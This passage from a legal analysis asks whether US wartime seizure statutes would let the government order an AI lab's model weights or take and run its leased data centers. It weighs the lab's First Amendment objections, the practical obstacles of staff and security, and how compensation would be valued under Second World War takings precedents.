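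The government could reply that it is ordering a tool, not a statement. A model that sorts satellite images or guides a drone expresses very little, and people would not mistake its output on a classified network for the lab's opinions. It could cite *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which the Court upheld a law that withheld federal money from universities that shut out military recruiters. The Court reasoned that the law regulated the schools' conduct, not their speech, and that nobody would assume the schools agreed with the recruiters. Several justices in *Moody* also doubted how far that decision's own reasoning extends.

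The outcome would probably depend on what the government wanted the lab to change. If the Army only wanted the model to stop refusing to identify enemy vehicles, a court might treat the training as engineering. If the order required the model to argue that autonomous weapons are morally acceptable, the lab would have a much stronger claim. Many orders would fall in between, because training that removes a refusal can also change what a model says about the subject.

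The objection is weaker against an order for the existing model without usage restrictions, because the lab would only have to give up a promise it normally asks for, not create or change anything. The D.C. Circuit's decision may give the government some help here. According to Bot Mutiny, the court found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because the company refused an essential contract term, not because it supported more regulation of AI. But that finding answered a claim of retaliation in a case where the government had stopped buying from the company, so the court did not have to decide whether the government may compel a company to produce something against its beliefs.

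Even if retraining is speech, the government could still try to show a compelling need and no less restrictive way to meet it. Courts would give that need great weight in wartime. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend Anthropic's exclusion, it was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". But Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised the same concerns. If another lab would willingly supply a suitable model, the government would struggle to explain why it had to force an unwilling lab to retrain its own.

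A lab could also claim that the government placed the order to punish its opinions. That claim would depend less on the order's content than on the government's motive. Judge Lin relied heavily on officials' public statements, including Hegseth's attack on Anthropic's "arrogance", and concluded that the officials wanted to make an example of the company. An administration planning to use a seizure statute would do better to say little about the lab and document why the armed forces needed its model.

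## Whether an AI lab's compute could be taken and run

If Anthropic refused a valid Army order under section 3816 for a copy of Claude's weights, the President could take possession of any "plant, mine, or other facility" of the company, but Anthropic has little that fits that description. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for selling shares to the public, lists a San Francisco mailbox as the address of its principal executive offices. Most of the computers that train and run Claude belong to other companies. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and that by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

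### Whether a data center is a plant

*OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells machines for data centers, calling OpenAI's sites "AI factories". The government's lawyers would surely repeat the phrase, but a seller's marketing language is poor evidence of what a statute means.

Under section 3816, whether the government could take and run a lab's compute depends mostly on whether its order to the lab is valid. To uphold an order for Anthropic's model weights, a court would have to decide that the weights are an "article". The data center where Anthropic trained the model would then have produced an article, which seems enough to make it an "other facility". Anthropic could argue that this phrase covers only places that produce physical goods, as plants and mines do, because courts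 often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things like the earlier items. But that argument would be hard to sustain once a court had decided that weights are an article.

Section 4882 is the better law for ordering a model, because it covers "products", but it lets the President take only a plant that is "equipped to manufacture" military supplies or that could readily become a plant for "manufacturing" them. Few people would say that a lab manufactures a model, and a court would decide for itself what "manufacture" means. The Montgomery Ward case depended on the meaning of "production", a looser word. Time described the trial judge turning from his law books to his dictionaries to define it. A judge who did the same with "manufacture" would probably rule for the lab. A wartime order could therefore bind a lab that has no plant the President could take under the same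 section.

The Navy statute's wording fits data centers best, since it defines "factory" to include any building used for "any process". In 1917 Congress was presumably thinking of industrial processes such as smelting, but a court could reasonably apply the phrase to computing. A refused order supports a seizure under that statute only if the company has a factory equipped to produce ships or war material for the Navy. Few data centers are equipped for that, but the requisition clause has no such condition.

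### Who owns the compute

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers through satellite images and permits, ranks Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest AI data center by power, followed by New Carlisle in Indiana and Abilene in Texas. Anthropic uses the first two and OpenAI uses the third, but neither lab owns the chips. Amazon owns the chips at New Carlisle, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists Oracle as the owner at Abilene. The Decoder reported that a developer called Crusoe would operate the Abilene site, with money from the investment firm Blue Owl, and that Oracle would lease it for 15 years.

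The table shows what the President could probably take under section 3816 if the lab refused an order and nobody else did.

| Site | Owner | AI user | What the lab's refusal would reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | Probably nothing |
| Colossus 1, Memphis | SpaceXAI | Anthropic | Probably nothing, although Anthropic uses all of it |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | Probably nothing if Anthropic refused; the site if SpaceXAI did |
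| Abilene, Texas | Oracle owns the chips; Crusoe operates the site | OpenAI | Probably nothing |
| "Anthropic Direct" sites | Partner companies | Anthropic | Arguably the whole site |
| Pike County, Ohio, from 2028 | SB Energy | OpenAI | Uncertain |
| Google's own data centers | Google | Google DeepMind | Any of them, if Google refused |

Section 3816 covers a facility "of such person", meaning the person who received the order. This includes a facility that person rents, though a lab would argue that it means only one it owns. Many manufacturers rent their factories, and Congress can hardly have meant to exempt them. The section also lets the President place orders with anyone "operating" a plant. Similarly, the Navy statute applies to a person "owning, leasing, or operating" a factory and then lets the President take any factory "of such person", so the phrase can evidently include a leased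 one.

An ordinary cloud customer, though, buys computing and neither leases nor operates the building. The provider maintains the machines and controls access to the building. A company that ships all its goods by rail does not make the railroad its own facility. Colossus 1 is a harder case for this reasoning because Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all of its capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. But the contract is for a service. Willison (2026) quotes the prospectus of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, which describes "Cloud Services Agreements" for the two Memphis sites at $1.25 billion a month. Either party can end them on 90 days' notice.

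Section 4882 more explicitly requires the refusal to come from the person "owning or operating" the plant, and Anthropic does not appear to do either at New Carlisle. Where a lab does operate a site, the "or" favors the government, because the lab's refusal is enough even if the landlord has done nothing wrong.

Anthropic is making its compute easier to reach with a government order. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a program called Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the land and power and manage the data centers, and Anthropic leases the compute. Anthropic wants to depend less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it. Global Data Center Hub adds that these sites are dedicated to Anthropic and that partners operate them on its behalf, with the first in operation since this year. A company that leases a whole site and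 has a partner run it is close to a manufacturer in a rented factory, so an order to Anthropic alone might be enough to take and run the compute.

If the government seized a lab's compute, the landlord would still have an interest to protect. Macquarie (2026) announced in August that its funds and GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves, would own a new company that builds sites for Anthropic. The government could probably take Anthropic's place as tenant, but taking the sites from their owners as well might draw a complaint from Singapore.

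OpenAI's position is less clear. Hsiao (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing*, describes OpenAI's shift from building compute to renting it. OpenAI has since leased the Ohio campus for 20 years, but SB Energy will own and operate it. The Department of Energy controls part of the land, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease for 8GW Ohio AI Campus With Nvidia Backing* (2026). That might give the government some influence over the project, but controlling the land does not by itself give it the right to run the computers there.

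### When the cloud provider needs its own order

To take New Carlisle under section 3816, the government would have to place an order with Amazon and wait for Amazon to refuse or fail to fill it. It is not obvious what the government could order. Computing time is probably a service, which the section does not cover. The Army could order a copy of Claude from Amazon, since the section counts a facility as capable if it is "furnishing" the goods. But Amazon would answer that the file belongs to Anthropic and that it cannot supply a copy because it has no right to make one.

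The DPA offers an easier route because it covers services. The Army could place a rated order for computing time with Amazon, which would have to put the Army's work ahead of Anthropic's. Amazon would have little reason to refuse, and the DPA would protect it from a claim by Anthropic. The government could thus displace a lab from rented machines without seizing anything or sending the lab an order. The order to Amazon would not give the government the right to run Claude on those machines.

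In wartime, the Navy statute's requisition clause would avoid the ownership problem, because neither Amazon's ownership of the data center nor Anthropic's refusal would matter. A court would still have to accept that a data center is a factory and that the clause applies beyond naval suppliers.

Officials would also have to identify which data centers the lab uses. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says that a site's chip owner and user may be unclear from the outside, and Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* marks Anthropic's use of a data center in Mississippi as speculative. The DPA lets the President demand information from companies, so the government could learn more than satellite images show. But a lab can still move work to another site in less time than lawyers need to draft a seizure order.

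### Shared sites and sites abroad

Three AI companies use Colossus 2: SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor, which makes a coding tool. According to SpaceX's prospectus, SpaceX was training its own Grok 5 model there in May. If SpaceXAI refused an order, the President could take the site, and Anthropic and Cursor could lose capacity even though neither had refused an order. They don't own the site, so in court they would have to rely on their contracts with a company that no longer controlled its machines.

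The Navy statute expressly lets the President take part of a factory. The other two laws do not mention parts, but a court would probably allow a partial seizure, since it harms the owner less than a full one. The Army did something similar in 1942, when it at first took only the S. A. Woods shell plant. Abilene would be easy to divide because it has eight buildings. O'Brien (2026) reported that Microsoft was taking over a project at the same complex after OpenAI declined it. The government could not treat Microsoft's buildings as part of OpenAI's site just because they are next door.

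A data center also needs electricity to run. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* notes that xAI put gas turbines for that data center just across the state line in Mississippi. When opponents asked a court to shut the turbines down, xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them, according to Cleanview. An agency that took the computers would also need the turbines, or an agreement with their owner.

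None of the three statutes lets the President take a plant in another country. Courts presume that American laws apply only at home unless Congress clearly provides otherwise, and American officers would have no authority in a Malaysian data center anyway. Epoch AI lists two large sites in Malaysia, and Park describes Anthropic's compute as spread over three continents. An order would still bind an American lab, which could fill it by sending a copy of the weights just as well from Europe as from Indiana. But unlike a steelmaker with a foreign warehouse, a lab that lost its American sites could keep serving customers from abroad for a while.

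### Weights, keys and customer data

All three laws let the President take possession of a plant, facility or factory, and none mentions software or data. If a lab operates its own site, the government has a good argument that possession includes the programs installed there. Section 3816 lets an agency "operate" the facility, which it cannot do with blank machines, and people would expect a seized mill to include its rollers. Roosevelt's standard orders went further, covering other assets used in a plant's operations, "wherever situated". But courts rarely tested those words, and today's statutes do not contain them. A court might accept that possession covers whatever the machines need to run, but not unrelated research files on the same network.

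In a rented data center, the building and the model weights have different owners. If Amazon refused an order and the government seized its New Carlisle data center, the government would control access to Anthropic's weights there but would have no clear right to use them. It would need a separate refusal by Anthropic. Even then, the weights would be in Amazon's facility, and the statute covers a facility "of such person", meaning the company that refused.

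Seizing an AI lab would raise a problem that seizing a steel mill did not, because the government could copy what it found there. When possession ends, the owner gets the plant back, and the government keeps only the goods it has paid for. If the Army ordered the weights, it could keep its copy as one of those goods. But the statutes let the government use a plant only while it holds it, and do not give it permanent copies of everything inside, such as an unreleased model and the source code for training it. The owner would have trouble proving that every copy was gone.

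A lab may also encrypt its weights and keep the keys elsewhere, or split each key among several employees. Section 3816 does not expressly require anyone to hand over a key. But the company must still fill the order, so if executives withheld the key to a file the Army had ordered, that would be evidence of a willful refusal. The felony provision does not seem to cover an engineer who holds part of a key but is not an officer, although a court could order the company to produce what it controls.

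The government's authority to see a lab's trade secrets is less doubtful than its authority to disclose them. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without legal authority, which would matter if the government brought in a competitor to run the site. Seizing a data center would also give the government only some of what the lab knows about training, because much of that knowledge is in documents and people's heads.

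Customers' prompts and files belong to the customers, who have not refused any order. Officials generally need a warrant to make an online service hand over private messages, and a finding that the Army needs goods promptly is not a warrant. If the government read customers' conversations merely because it was running the computers, it would risk a lawsuit that it would probably lose. It would be safer to leave that data with the company's own staff.

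### Keeping the lab running

The wartime practice of leaving a seized plant's managers in charge worked best when the problem was a strike. If a lab has refused an order on principle, its managers and researchers may also refuse to work for the agency that takes over.

The government could not make a seized lab's employees stay. It no longer has a draft to threaten them with, and the Constitution forbids forced labor except as punishment for a crime. U.S. Code section 3816(e) keeps federal and state employment standards in force at a seized plant, so the agency running it could not demand unlimited hours by declaring the work urgent. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, also generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Competitors are keen to hire them. In October, for example, OpenAI put Uday Ruddarraju, who had run infrastructure at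 xAI, in charge of its data center and compute operation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation*).

The researchers might not even have to change employers. Possessing a data center gives the government no shares or board seats. At Anthropic, a trust will elect most of the directors, and the founders will hold just over half of the votes on most other matters. That board could have its staff work on compute the government had not taken, so the agency would have the machines but not the researchers.

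The government would then need people who understood the software. Forlini reports that Anthropic spent years building a system that distributes its work among four kinds of chips. New Carlisle uses Amazon's Trainium2 chips, and engineers who know only Nvidia's would need time to learn them. The government might hire another lab, as it brought in the Murray Company to run S. A. Woods. But Murray was not a competitor in the shell business and did not have to learn Woods's most valuable secrets, whereas engineers from a competitor such as Google would have to learn Anthropic's.

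A seizure could also cut off the lab's existing customers. The agency may operate the facility only to produce what the government requires, which would not obviously include serving civilian customers such as law firms. It could let the company keep serving them on spare capacity. If it did not, the damage could outlast the seizure, because customers "can walk at any time", according to the headline of Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. That would raise the question of how much compensation the government owes.

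A seizure would also make theft easier, at least at first. Posting soldiers outside, which can protect a shell plant, wouldn't stop a thief from copying model weights remotely. The agency would have to give new people access to the most sensitive systems while the old security team was deciding whether to leave. If officials rushed to get access, they might remove the precautions that had kept the weights safe.

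The agency would mostly have to use its own judgment about safety testing. Section 3816(e) preserves laws on the safety "of employees", which cover fire exits and working hours but not tests of whether a model helps people build weapons or misbehaves when it works alone. The agency could rely to some extent on the lab's earlier tests if the model was unchanged. A retrained model would need new tests, and the people best able to run them might be among the first to resign.

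### What the government may use the lab for

Section 3816 lets an agency take a facility "to operate it", and only for producing articles or materials. A President who wanted to stop a lab from building a dangerous model could not easily use it, because switching the computers off would not be operating them. Under Section 4882, the President "may manufacture" needed products in a seized plant, which makes it slightly easier to justify leaving the plant idle, and the Navy statute allows use "at such times and in such manner" as the President thinks necessary. But all three are supply laws, so if officials had said publicly that they wanted to halt the lab's research, the owner could quote them in court.

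A lawful seizure might slow a lab's research as a side effect, because chips used for military work cannot train the next commercial model at the same time. But it would be an unreliable way to enforce a pause, since a seizure covers only particular sites and the lab could rent replacement chips if any were available.

These laws also mostly do not let the government direct research. An agency could train a model that the Army had ordered, and its staff would have to solve technical problems along the way. But it could not use section 3816 to assign a lab's scientists to open-ended work, such as developing new training methods, because a method is not an article. The President would need other authority, or the lab's consent, for anything like a national AI project.

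The permitted purpose may also limit how long the government can stay, although today's statutes, unlike the 1943 law, set no deadline. If the Army ordered only a copy of the weights, an agency could fill that order in an afternoon by copying the file. Anthropic would then argue that nothing remained to be produced and the government had to leave. The government could answer that section 3816 covers whatever articles it "may" require, including later ones, though it would be wise to order those articles before relying on them to justify staying.

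### Running an existing model or training a new one

A government that wanted to run an existing model would need the weights, the software to serve them and some suitable chips. It would not need a site the size of New Carlisle to serve a few thousand analysts. The military already runs fixed copies of Claude on its own systems, so it knows how to do this on a small scale, and it could buy more computing under the DPA. A small team could keep the model running for months, although rivals' models would soon overtake it.

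Yet section 3816 is a poor fit for this use, because an agency that ran a model to answer questions would probably be providing a service rather than making a product. The government would do better to use the seizure to obtain the file and then run the model elsewhere. The same objection applies under section 4882, which lets the government "manufacture products". The objection is weakest under the Navy statute, which lets the President "use" a factory more or less as he likes.

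Training a new model fits section 3816 better, because the finished weights are arguably an article and the data center produces them, but it is much harder in practice. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and that bigger sites make it easier to train more capable models. The government would therefore want one of the largest sites, and at most of those a lab's refusal does not count as the owner's. It would also need the training data, the source code and the researchers who know what to do when a training run goes wrong. If the researchers left, the agency might be unable to produce the model even if the seizure was legally sound.

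## What the government would have to pay

A government that seized a lab's data center would owe rent for it, but the building and machines would probably be only a small part of the lab's losses. Customers might leave, research would stop, and the model could be out of date by the time the government left. The law is largely unsettled on how much of these losses the government would have to pay for. The closest precedents involve a warehouse, a laundry and a coal mine that the government took over during the Second World War.

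### A price for goods and a rent for the plant

The Selective Service and wartime powers statutes require the government to pay fair compensation for goods supplied under an order and a fair "rental" for a seized plant. If the agency running a seized battery factory used up the company's lithium, the government would owe money for that too.

Neither law explains how to calculate these amounts. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation," so Congress can promise an owner more than that but not less. If a court decided that "rental" meant only what a tenant would pay for the building, the owner could still claim anything more that the Constitution requires.

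Courts usually start from the market price. Justice Felix Frankfurter explained in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) that the government pays for value that one owner could transfer to another. It does not pay for what the property is worth to the government or for an owner's personal attachment to it.

A copy of a leading lab's model weights has no obvious market price, because the lab sells access to the model and rarely sells the weights themselves. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million over two years, would be some evidence of what a willing buyer pays. Anthropic could argue that a buyer would pay more for a copy without usage restrictions. But it would receive nothing for the use of its model in ways it finds wrong, because that objection has no market value.

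### Suing after the seizure

Under the Selective Service and wartime powers, the President does not have to pay before taking possession. The Supreme Court has long allowed payment to follow a taking, as long as the owner has a reliable way to get the money. This is one reason an owner may struggle to get an injunction.

An owner would normally sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the United States. The owner has six years to file, and a judge decides the case without a jury. The Treasury pays most such judgments from a standing fund, so Congress does not have to approve each payment.

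The government can also start the case itself by asking a district court to condemn the property, and a jury may then set the amount. It did this with the warehouse and the laundry, but it took the coal mine by executive order and left the owner to sue. A seizure under section 3816 would probably resemble the coal case, and the owner could wait a long time. The government held the mine for five months in 1943, and the Supreme Court did not rule on the payment until April 1951.

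Courts add interest to make up for the delay, and the laundry received 6 percent. Anthropic could probably afford to wait. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). A small lab might go bankrupt before it won. The owner would also owe tax on the award, because the U.S. Supreme Court has treated compensation for a wartime business seizure as ordinary income.

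### Rent for property the company leases

General Motors had a 20-year lease, starting in 1928, on a Chicago warehouse where it stored car parts. In June 1942 the government condemned the use of about 93,000 square feet of it for a year, and the company cleared the space in 11 days, tearing out its storage bins. A jury awarded $38,597.86, or about 40 cents a square foot, which was less than the roughly $40,000 in rent the company still owed its landlord for the year. The company offered to prove that it had spent more than $46,000 on moving and lost more than $31,000 in fixtures, but the trial judge would not hear that evidence.

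In *United States v. General Motors Corp.* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the jury should have asked what a temporary tenant would pay a company that had to move out and later return, instead of pricing empty space on a long lease. Moving costs would affect that price, and the government had to pay separately for the ruined fixtures. Otherwise, the Court feared, the government could take any property a year at a time and pay almost nothing for the disruption. But the company could not recover for lost goodwill or injury to its business.

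A lab that leased a whole data center would be in much the same position. The government would owe rent at the price of working AI chips at short notice, which is higher than the price on a long lease. Short-term compute costs "significantly more" than compute under Anthropic's multi-year deals, according to the company's filing, as quoted by Nolan. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026). The government might therefore owe a lab more than the lab pays its own landlord.

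The government could owe less than the market price if its own orders had driven that price up. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), a case about a requisitioned tugboat, the Supreme Court held that the government need not pay for an increase that its own wartime demand had caused. But most demand for AI chips in 2026 is commercial, so this rule would probably not reduce the payment by much.

A lab could also lose its claim under the terms of its lease. Commercial leases often include a clause that ends them automatically if the government condemns the property. In *United States v. Petty Motor Co.* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a tenant with such a clause had "contracted away any rights" to compensation, which left the money to the landlord. Whether such a clause covers a temporary seizure would depend on its wording.

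A lab that only buys computing from a cloud company would be worse off still. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a contract to buy steel plate at a good price. The government requisitioned the steelmaker's whole output for 1918, and the buyer got no compensation because the government had taken the steel and had only prevented the contract from being carried out. If the President seized Amazon's New Carlisle data center after Amazon refused an order, Anthropic's claim for its lost capacity would probably fail for the same reason.

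### Customers who leave

The Kimball Laundry Company was a family business in Omaha with about 180 employees. The Army took its plant in November 1942 to wash soldiers' clothes. It kept most of the staff and left one of the three brothers who owned most of the company in charge. The company had no other plant, so it stopped serving its customers until the Army left in March 1946. A jury awarded $70,000 a year in rent, or $252,000 in all, and $45,776.03 for damage beyond ordinary wear and tear. The company offered to prove that it had lost all of its customers' business, but the trial court refused to consider that loss.

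The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the company could also claim compensation for the loss of its customers. If the government takes a building permanently, the owner can usually move the business elsewhere and keep its customers. But Kimball could not sensibly buy a second laundry when the Army might return the first one the following year, so the government had in effect taken the customers along with the plant. Justice William O. Douglas dissented, arguing that the Army had no use for those customers and was being made to pay for something it never received. He also found it strange that an owner could get more for a temporary taking than for a permanent one.

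Even under this ruling, Kimball had to prove with "solid evidence" that a buyer would have paid for its customer relationships. It could recover only what those relationships would have earned while the Army held the laundry, which might not cover the loss of customers who never came back. Justice Wiley Rutledge, who cast the fifth vote, doubted that the majority's theories of valuation would work in practice.

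An AI lab's compensation would depend on whether it could keep serving customers on other computers. If the government took one of ten sites, the lab's case would be closer to General Motors, and a court might count the cost of moving its work but not the customers it lost. If the government took nearly all of its compute, the case would be closer to Kimball. The lab would also have good records of what each customer spends, which would help prove its case. Customers who pay by use provided $26.3 billion, or 79 percent, of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Those customers can leave quickly, though, so the government would argue that a buyer would not pay much for the relationships.

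### Losses while the government is in charge

The government seized the Pewee Coal Company's mine, along with many others, on May 1, 1943, to prevent a national strike. As in most wartime seizures, little changed at the mine. According to the U.S. Court of Claims' *Pewee Coal Co. v. United States* (1950), the company's president stayed on as operating manager. The mine lost $36,128.96 before the government left in October. The Court of Claims awarded the company only $2,241.26, most of it for wage increases that the War Labor Board had ordered.

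All nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that even this light control was a taking, but they split over who should bear the losses. Justice Hugo Black and three others thought a government that runs a business should get its profits and cover its losses, even if the owner would have lost more. Justice Stanley Reed thought this rule would be disastrous for a government that took over a railroad with a long record of losses. He would have made the government pay only for losses it caused, such as the extra wages. The other four justices would have awarded nothing. Reed's vote decided the case. Lower courts usually follow the narrowest ground that supports a judgment, so his view is probably the safer guide.

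Suppose a lab was already losing $500 million a quarter, and its quarterly loss grew to $4 billion during a seizure because customers left. Black would have made the government cover the full $4 billion. Under Reed's approach, the government would owe at most the extra $3.5 billion, and the lab would have to show that the seizure had driven the customers away, since some might have left anyway for a rival's better model.

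The government might owe nothing for similar losses if it never took possession. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close so that their workers and equipment could go to more urgent work. The owners sued for compensation, but the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1958 because the government had not occupied or used the mines. By the same reasoning, a rated order that made a lab's civilian customers wait would probably not entitle the lab to rent, though the government would still have to pay for the service it ordered.

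### Research time, aging models and copied weights

Lost research may be the hardest loss for a lab to get compensated for. If the government used a lab's chips for three months, the next model might come out three months late, and the lab could lose customers for years afterward. A court would probably regard most of those later losses as too speculative to compensate. The lab would do better to claim the cost of renting other chips so that its researchers could keep working. That cost resembles the moving costs in the General Motors case, and the lab could prove it with invoices.

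A model also loses value quickly as better ones appear. The owner in the laundry case wanted the difference in its plant's value between the Army's arrival and departure. The Supreme Court rejected that method, but the rent did include normal depreciation, which could be very large for a model. If a model cost $4 billion to train and stayed competitive for a year, straight-line depreciation would be $1 billion a quarter, far more than for an ordinary factory of the same value. A lab could claim this only if a court accepted that the model was part of what the government had taken.

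If officials copied an unreleased model and kept the copy, a temporary rent would not cover the lab's loss, because the lab would have permanently lost exclusive control of the model. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so the lab would have a separate claim. The value of that claim is hard to estimate because it depends on where the copy ends up. The lab might lose few sales if the copy stayed on a classified network, but a copy that reached a competitor could destroy most of the model's commercial value.

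It is less certain that the government would have to pay if hackers stole the weights while an agency ran the data center. The government would argue that the thieves had taken them. The lab could respond that the laundry received money for damage beyond ordinary wear and tear on the theory that any tenant would owe it, and that a tenant whose carelessness lets thieves in should also pay for what they take. No court seems to have applied that theory to stolen data.

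### A quarter's rent for Anthropic

Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 show how much the compensation would depend on the valuation method. Nolan reports revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. The loss included $2 billion in non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations.

The example assumes that the government takes everything Anthropic uses for one quarter, which is more than the seizure statutes would probably allow. It also assumes that:

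- the quarter would otherwise have had the same results as the third quarter;
- the government pays the compute bills for that quarter;
- Anthropic owns $1 billion of equipment, a rough guess based on the $482 million that Global Data Center Hub reports it spent in the first half of the year;
- the equipment lasts four years, and its owner should earn 10 percent a year on it;
- the whole company is worth $1.5 trillion, the value at its initial share price of $83 that Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, reports, and its investors also expect 10 percent a year.

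| Basis for the rent | Calculation | One quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | $62.5 million of depreciation plus a $25 million return | About $88 million |
| Reported operating profit | Anthropic made a loss | Zero |
| Operating profit without the donation charges | $2 billion minus $567 million | About $1.4 billion |
| Going-concern value, by earnings | The asset rent, plus profit above a normal return on the equipment | About $1.5 billion |
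| Going-concern value, by share price | A quarter of 10 percent of $1.5 trillion | $37.5 billion |

Going-concern value is what a working business is worth beyond its buildings and machines. The largest figure in the table is more than 400 times the asset rent, although both are for the same three months.

The asset figure is almost certainly too low, because it values Anthropic like a company that rents out a few computers. The government would prefer that figure, or might argue from the reported loss that the business had no profit to replace. But the Supreme Court recognized in the laundry case that even a business losing money can have valuable customers. Anthropic could argue for its adjusted operating income of $2.463 billion, which excludes stock-based pay as well as the donation charges. That seems too high, since the company would have to pay its employees in some form.

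The share-price figure is too high. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion mostly for profits they expect years from now, which the company would still have a chance to earn after the government left. Under *Kimball Laundry*, Anthropic could recover only the value of temporary control. The earnings method is closest to what the Court suggested, so about $1.5 billion is the most defensible figure on these assumptions.

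Lasting damage could be much larger than any of the rents. If a seizure permanently reduced Anthropic's value by 1 percent, its shareholders would lose $15 billion, which they probably could not recover. They would also have trouble proving that the seizure caused the loss, because share prices move for other reasons. On the first day of trading, the shares closed 17 percent above the IPO price, at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). That rise added about $250 billion to the company's value without any change in its business.

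Losing customers would quickly deepen Anthropic's losses because most of its compute costs are fixed. If a fifth of its revenue disappeared and its costs stayed the same, a quarterly loss of $567 million would grow to almost $4 billion.

Anthropic also had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, but it could not add that sum to its claim, because the payments run to 2045 and buy capacity it could use after a seizure ended. EconoTimes reports that $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months of September 30, or about $17.5 billion a quarter if spread evenly. If the government took all the compute but left Anthropic to pay for it, the rent would have to rise by roughly that amount. Some of the contracts require payment even for unused capacity, so Anthropic could not avoid those payments by moving out. About $213.8 billion of the commitments come with termination rights or conditions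 that have not yet been met, and the government would argue that Anthropic should use those rights to limit its losses.

### Taking control through the shares

The government might pay less by taking control of the company than by seizing all its property, according to Porcaro's *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (2026). In Porcaro's example of an ordinary company with 100 million shares at $2 each, the government could gain control by taking every share for $200 million or just over half for $102 million. At Anthropic, control and economic value are almost entirely separate. The trust elects most of the board through Class T shares, and the founders hold their majority of the other votes through a single Class F share. Anthropic states in its filing that neither class has any economic rights.

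The government could buy every ordinary share, for well over $1 trillion, and still not control the board. Porcaro suggests that it might instead condemn the two special classes of stock. They would probably cost something, because control of Anthropic has value, but perhaps far less than the $1.4 trillion valuation the company was then seeking. Other shareholders might have a weak claim, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may put its mission ahead of profit, and because its filing warns that the trust may act against shareholders' interests. Porcaro acknowledges that the approach would be novel, courts might be skeptical and engineers might leave.

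The argument points to a real weakness in this kind of ownership structure, but the discount could be smaller than Porcaro suggests. The special shares have no market price, so a court would have to estimate what a buyer would pay for control. If that price were only 5 percent of the company's value, the government would owe $75 billion. Ordinary shareholders also have a better claim than Porcaro allows. They accepted that a trust might put safety ahead of profit, but not that the government might take over and give the Pentagon the company's models for free.

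The larger obstacle is legal authority, because the three seizure statutes do not cover shares. The President would need a new law from Congress to condemn shares, and an attempt without one would look much like Truman's seizure of the steel mills. The government could buy shares, as it did with Intel, but that requires a willing seller, and Anthropic's trust and founders would presumably refuse to sell.

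If the government condemned the control shares, it would pay once and could keep them indefinitely. When it rents a seized plant, by contrast, it pays for as long as it stays, may have to cover losses it causes, and must eventually return the plant. As the controlling shareholder, the government would generally not be liable for the company's debts, so Anthropic would still owe the $895 billion. Controlling the board would also give the government control over the company's unreleased models, foreign operations and research plans, which possessing a data center would not.

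An owner whose plant the government seizes keeps its own board and lawyers and can sue the government over the rent. But if the government controlled Anthropic's board, it could tell the company not to sue, and the remaining shareholders would have to bring the case themselves.
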